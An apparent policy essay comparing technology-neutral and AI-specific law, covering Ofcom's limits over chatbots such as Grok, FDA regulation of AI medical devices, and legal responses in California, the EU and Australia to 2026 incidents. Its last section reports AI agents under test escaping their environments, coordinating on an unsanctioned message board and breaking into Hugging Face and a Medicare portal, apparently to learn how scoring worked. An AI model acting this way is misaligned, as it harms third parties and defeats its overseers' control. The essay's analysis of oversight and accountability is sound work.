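Britain's policy of leaving AI to existing regulators made Ofcom the obvious body to deal with harmful chatbots, because it enforces the Online Safety Act. The Act became law on 26 October 2023 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*), almost eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, so its drafters would have known of the chatbot. In February 2023, in response to a parliamentary question about whether the bill covered ChatGPT, the minister, Lord Parkinson, said it was designed to be technology-neutral to future-proof it (Parallel Parliament, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He repeated the claim in the Lords that July but conceded that more might be needed (Church in Parliament, 2023).

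The Online Safety Act isn't limited to a particular technology, but its duties apply to only three kinds of service. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists them as services where users share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. Whether the Act covers a chatbot therefore depends on how the chatbot works.

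| Chatbot | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| An account on a social network that posts its replies publicly | Covered, because users share the content |
| An assistant that searches several websites before answering | Covered as a search service, for what it finds |
| A private companion that can produce pornographic images | Must check users' ages |
| A private companion that answers from its own model and can't produce pornography | Not covered |

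The Act is technology-neutral but quite specific about the source of content. Its drafters assumed that harmful material online comes from other users or from websites, but a chatbot can compose it for one person in private. Clarke found the same fault in the Australian rule on vehicle noise, whose drafters wrote it around the danger that older cars posed.

A wider trigger, such as exposing anyone in Britain to illegal content, would have covered every chatbot, but also personal e-mail and ordinary company websites, which Parliament had good reasons to leave out. The drafters had to limit the law's scope, and they chose the services that people were worried about when the project began in 2018 and 2019.

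For two years it was unclear which generative AI services the Online Safety Act covered. In November 2024, after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explained how the Act would apply. In July 2025 a House of Commons committee recommended legislation to cover generative AI platforms. That November its chair said that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act already covered them, according to Westminster Brief.

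### Grok

The gap became a national scandal within weeks. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children, and share them on the social network X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026).

Grok was also available as a separate service. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of the way the Act relates to chatbots. Although the same model could make the same picture in both places, Ofcom could act on it only if it appeared on X. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, but these checks only stop children from seeing a picture and do not protect the woman in it.

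Criminal law covered part of the gap from 6 February, when it became an offence to make such an image of an adult without consent or to ask for one to be made. The offence made the user liable but did not require the company to prevent the image.

Ofcom has had the same difficulty with companion chatbots. Its case against Novi, whose service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain, concerns only age checks, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. A private chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself would break no duty under the Act if it neither searched the web nor offered pornography. Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

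The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, admitted that the Act itself had an "uneven application" to generative AI. They proposed a power for ministers to extend it by regulation to AI services it did not cover, which they said would let the government consult on new risks and then move quickly. In March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but the government preferred to extend Ofcom's regime, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

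The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gave ministers the power to regulate chatbots, but they still had to write the regulations. They opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December 2026 and plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, as well as chatbots. The Act also created new offences, which Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes as aimed at generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material.

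Parliament passed the enabling law a little over nine months after the committee's recommendation in July 2025, and the full fix will take at least 18 months from that recommendation. That is quick for a statute. But Parliament is fixing a technology-neutral law by adding an AI-specific clause, headed "Power to amend Online Safety Act 2023: AI", which is awkward for supporters of neutral mandates.

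### What Ofcom could already do

Some of the people who designed the Online Safety Act think Ofcom has also neglected powers it does have. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records a hearing in November with four of them. Jeremy Wright, the former minister who began work on the Act, said it allows "more action than the regulator is prepared to take". He still defended its broad duty of care, arguing that a list of dos and don'ts would go out of date almost as soon as it was written. Wright admitted he was not an impartial observer.

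Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the duty of care, said she had assumed that Ofcom would go further without explicit instructions. Parliament gave Ofcom a general duty as well as a few particular ones, but Ofcom's codes concentrate on matters that the Act specifically mentions, such as systems for taking down illegal content and age checks for pornography. This is some of the best evidence for Wheeler's argument that a hazard needs its own place in an agency's remit.

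A more sympathetic explanation is that a regulator that fines a company under a general duty has to persuade a court that its reading of the duty is right, which is much easier when the duty is specific. Damian Collins, who led Parliament's review of the draft bill, disagrees with Ofcom about whether platforms must look for illegal content before anyone complains, which suggests that the wording of the duty is part of the problem. Even a clear case can move slowly. In October, nine months after its investigation of X began, Ofcom reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

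### How medical purpose took in software

The FDA has done much more to regulate AI, using an old definition of a device. US law defines a device as an instrument, machine, "contrivance" or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Legislators wrote this for physical objects, but a program that detects tumours in scans has the same purpose as an instrument that does so. The FDA authorised its first AI devices in 1995 and had authorised 1,614 by its list update of 4 September 2026, a date given in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

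The AI-based devices that the FDA has authorised are mostly tools for reading images. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* lists 1,230 of them, or 76%, under radiology. About 96% came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA could authorise them without a legal definition of AI, which makes it the strongest example so far for people who favour mandates defined by purpose.

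Congress later narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded several kinds of software, including administrative programs, patient records and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle without treating disease. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The exclusions made the definition less overbroad, but they also gave developers new boundaries to dispute.

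### Approving a product that changes

The definition accommodated AI more easily than the approval process did. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A pacemaker does stay largely the same, but a developer may want to retrain an AI model every few months, and significant changes generally required a new submission. ICLE complains that this can keep an algorithm at its first and least accurate version.

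The FDA can authorise some changes to medical software in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. In the plan, which the FDA reviews before authorising the software, the company must describe the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new brand of scanner. It must also explain how it will test each change and assess what else the change could affect. It might promise to run the new version on 2,000 scans that radiologists have already labelled, and to release it only if it finds at least 95% of the tumours and raises no more false alarms than before. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release any version that passes without asking again. The company would still need to make a new submission if it wanted the software to look for broken ribs as well, because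 the plan doesn't cover that change.

The agency proposed the idea in April 2019, and Congress authorised it three years and eight months later, in December 2022. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans emerged as early as 2020, before Congress had approved them. The agency did not issue detailed guidance until December 2024, and it updated that guidance in August 2025. An agency that stretched its statute this way today would be taking a bigger risk, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

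These plans work only for changes that a company can foresee. ICLE would prefer the FDA to approve a company's systems for testing and monitoring, then allow continuous improvement within limits. The FDA tried something similar in a pilot with nine companies and concluded in 2022 that it would need new legislation. So the FDA could fix how it handles particular changes mostly on its own, but it could not change its basic practice of approving products without legislation.

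### A chatbot that is not a device

According to Mesko, the FDA has not authorised any device that uses generative AI, although many people ask chatbots about their health. It came closest in March 2026, when it gave a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The designation speeds up review but doesn't permit sale.

A product's legal status depends heavily on what its maker intends. Two companies could sell the same language model, one as a skin cancer checker and the other as a general assistant with a notice that it is not for medical use. Both products may give the same answer to a user who sends a photograph of a mole, but only the cancer checker is clearly a medical device. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, wording that closely follows the statute.

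Companies can't avoid FDA regulation just by adding a disclaimer, because the agency can also look at a product's design and marketing. But it has not said clearly where the limit lies. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper would rank a function's risk by how far the function directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Testing would draw on how medical schools train and assess doctors. Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions are devices. The paper acknowledges that "some or all" of the functions now in use may fall outside the FDA's focus.

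This gives companies an incentive to deny a medical purpose, since they can then reach far more patients with the same model without producing the evidence required of a company that admits one. The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act had the same fault, because its main duties also depended on the purpose a provider intended. Device makers that build on someone else's model face a further problem, because the FDA holds them responsible for the finished product even though the supplier may update the model. The agency has suggested that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models for device makers to rely on.

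The FDA also relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors, without any change to the statute. The Congressional Research Service calls this a "somewhat deregulatory approach". The FDA hasn't really begun to update its policy on general chatbots, because the discussion paper proposes no rule. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### Is a decision not to act a fault?

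Supporters of neutral mandates respond to much of this record by arguing that an agency's decision not to use its authority is a policy choice, and that an AI law wouldn't have stopped the same people from making it. ICLE goes further and calls forbearance an active strategy, in which regulators watch how companies use a technology and write rules once they know more.

The reply is fair to the FTC in the Rytr case, where the commissioners disputed both the agency's authority and the evidence of harm. AI-specific mandates can be reversed in this way too, as happened when President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI.

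ICLE's argument is less convincing about the FDA, which has been gathering views on generative AI since at least November 2024 without saying which chatbots it regulates. ICLE's own model of forbearance, the 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, had an end date and let regulators step in sooner after a serious incident, whereas a discussion paper has no end date and no provision for stepping in. Waiting for information is a strategy only if someone has decided what information would be enough to stop waiting.

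The reply doesn't help with Ofcom, which wanted to examine the standalone Grok service and found that it had no power to do so. The minister's assurance in 2023 that the bill was future-proof was wrong about the first big test.

Even where the choice is political, a legislature can make it harder for an agency to avoid choosing. It can require the agency to report regularly on a hazard and say whether its powers are adequate. For example, Congress recently gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of its 2026 funding to identify any changes in the law it needs in order to monitor AI devices after they go on sale.

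## One kind of incident under both designs: the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the research group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In June, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

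No evidence has emerged that a person ordered any of these break-ins. All three clauses against cloned-voice fraud left it unclear who would be liable if an AI agent acted on its own. Officials in California, Brussels and Canberra now have real cases of that kind, and their laws differ widely in how specifically they refer to AI.

### California's suit

California had both technology-neutral and AI-specific laws. SB 53, the nation's first law regulating frontier developers according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. But when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, the first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited only two laws, neither specific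 to AI.

One is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models in secure environments with constant oversight. The other is the law of public nuisance, which has been in California's Civil Code since 1872 and covers conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state alleges that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

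The wording of SB 53 may explain why the state relied on older law. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature had therefore foreseen this hazard, but set the reporting threshold so high that a break-in lasting two and a half days may not have met it.

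The state might still invoke SB 53 in the case, because the unfair competition law lets it rely on breaches of other statutes. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, which overlaps with the state's claim of deception.

OpenAI doesn't deny the break-in, which it announced on 21 July. The state says the company has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The claims that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI misled people and that it obstructed the state's investigation are still allegations. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" with blog posts and redacted messages.

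In Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The second claim may help OpenAI argue that its safeguards were no worse than its competitors', but it makes the attack harder to describe as unforeseeable.

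Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A general law has an advantage here, because someone drafting a law with hacking in mind would probably not have included false police reports. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, while the attorney general does not have to show such a loss.

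### The research exemption

Unlike a nuisance law from 1872, the EU AI Act has duties written specifically for the most capable models, but some lawyers dispute that it covers the break-ins, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The break-ins happened during tests, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. Legislators wanted laboratories to be able to experiment without the paperwork that a product needs.

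People familiar with the Commission's plans think the EU AI Act covers the incidents, which they say could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Article 55 gives this view some support. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing the model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if the Act covered nothing a company did before the sale.

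The Commission's argument is stronger if the company goes on to sell a version of the model it was testing, because the Commission can then treat the test as part of how the company assessed the product's risks. If the company never sells one, the exemption seems to apply as written. Article 2 denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, held outside the laboratory to gather data. The agents reached the real world by escaping from a laboratory, which hardly fits that definition.

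This is a dispute about the reach of a law that names AI. It concerns when the law's duties begin, not how the law defines AI. In Article 55, legislators accepted that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, but in Article 2 they kept a rule better suited to ordinary products, which rarely harm anyone while still in the laboratory.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and then sent them requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

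The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, probably because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. The dates may cause another dispute, because the duties already applied in July but the Commission gained its power to fine companies almost three weeks after the period that METR investigated.

### The Medicare portal

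Australia had no AI statute. In December 2025 its government dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely mainly on existing law. Two of those laws came closest to covering the Medicare breach.

The Privacy Act requires an agency or company that holds personal information to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected of a breach likely to cause serious harm. This duty falls on the organisation that was broken into, and the Act doesn't require the intruder to report the breach. If the organisation hasn't noticed the intrusion, it can't report it.

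The federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. A prosecutor would need to find such a person at OpenAI, and there may not be one if the agent acted on its own.

Nobody told the Australian government about the June breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning to regulate AI more tightly.

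Australia could close part of this gap with a law that doesn't mention AI. The law could require any company that discovers its software has entered someone else's computer system to tell the owner promptly, whether the software was an AI agent or a badly written web crawler. This would have shortened the three months of silence, provided OpenAI knew about the breach, but it would not have made anyone test the agent more safely.

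### Reporting, inspection, intent and speed

| | California | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had a duty to report? | The developer, but for a loss of control only if it caused death or injury | The developer, for serious incidents, if the Act covers tests | The organisation holding the data, if serious harm was likely |
| Who could investigate before harm? | The attorney general, on suspicion that a company was breaking the law | The AI Office, since August 2026, if the Act covers tests | No regulator with specific powers over AI testing |
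| Must anyone prove intent? | Not for unfair competition; nuisance may require knowledge of the danger | No, negligence is enough for a fine | Yes for the computer offence, no for the privacy duties |
| How long did it take? | Subpoena about 10 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, suit after 17 | Requests public after 12 weeks, no formal investigation announced after 19 | About three months before the government knew |

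The European reporting duty is the most demanding on paper. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, a developer should generally make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. But a deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident doesn't help if its monitoring misses the incident. According to California, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. So a reporting duty needs a monitoring duty too, and that need is one of the better arguments for rules written specifically for AI developers.

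California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had some influence over OpenAI before the attack under a general law, because his office supervises charities and a nonprofit founded OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, he negotiated concessions that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The binding agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report recounted in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

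Less than nine months later, the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Charity law gave the state an unusual chance to set safety conditions in advance, but only because of OpenAI's history. An ordinary company building the same models would not have to make such an agreement with the attorney general.

The fullest public account of the attack came from METR and Redwood, which had no legal power to demand anything. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact parts of their report, but they said that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions (beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints the statement).

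The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* contrasted OpenAI's terms with the access that US transport accident investigators get, and suggested legislation requiring companies to submit to investigation after incidents above a set severity. Investigators with that power could also examine near misses, which lawsuits over damage usually can't cover.

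Of the neutral laws, computer crime law fits the break-ins worst, even though it seems closest to the facts. Legislators wrote it for people who use computers to break into other computers, so it depends on what a person intended. The METR report describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but the law doesn't treat an AI model's reasoning as the knowledge of the company that runs it.

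Unfair competition law avoids the problem because liability depends on how the company behaved. Nuisance law avoids it less completely, since the courts in a California case about lead paint required proof that manufacturers had known of the danger when they promoted their product. That may be why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider for negligence, so on this point the Act and the general civil laws are closer to each other than to criminal law.

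The first official step came under general law. On 4 August, two weeks after the disclosure, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that fifteen states led by Iowa had told OpenAI to preserve its records. California served its investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued less than seven weeks later. Europe started more slowly partly because the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only two and a half months when its requests became public.

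California filed first, but the Commission could still finish sooner. The lead paint case began in 2000 and didn't end until 2019, with a $305 million settlement. The Commission can impose a fine itself, which the company can then challenge in court. By early December, neither California's suit nor the Commission's inquiry had produced an order against OpenAI or Anthropic. At the current rate estimated by METR, AI time horizons had already doubled once since the break-in became public.
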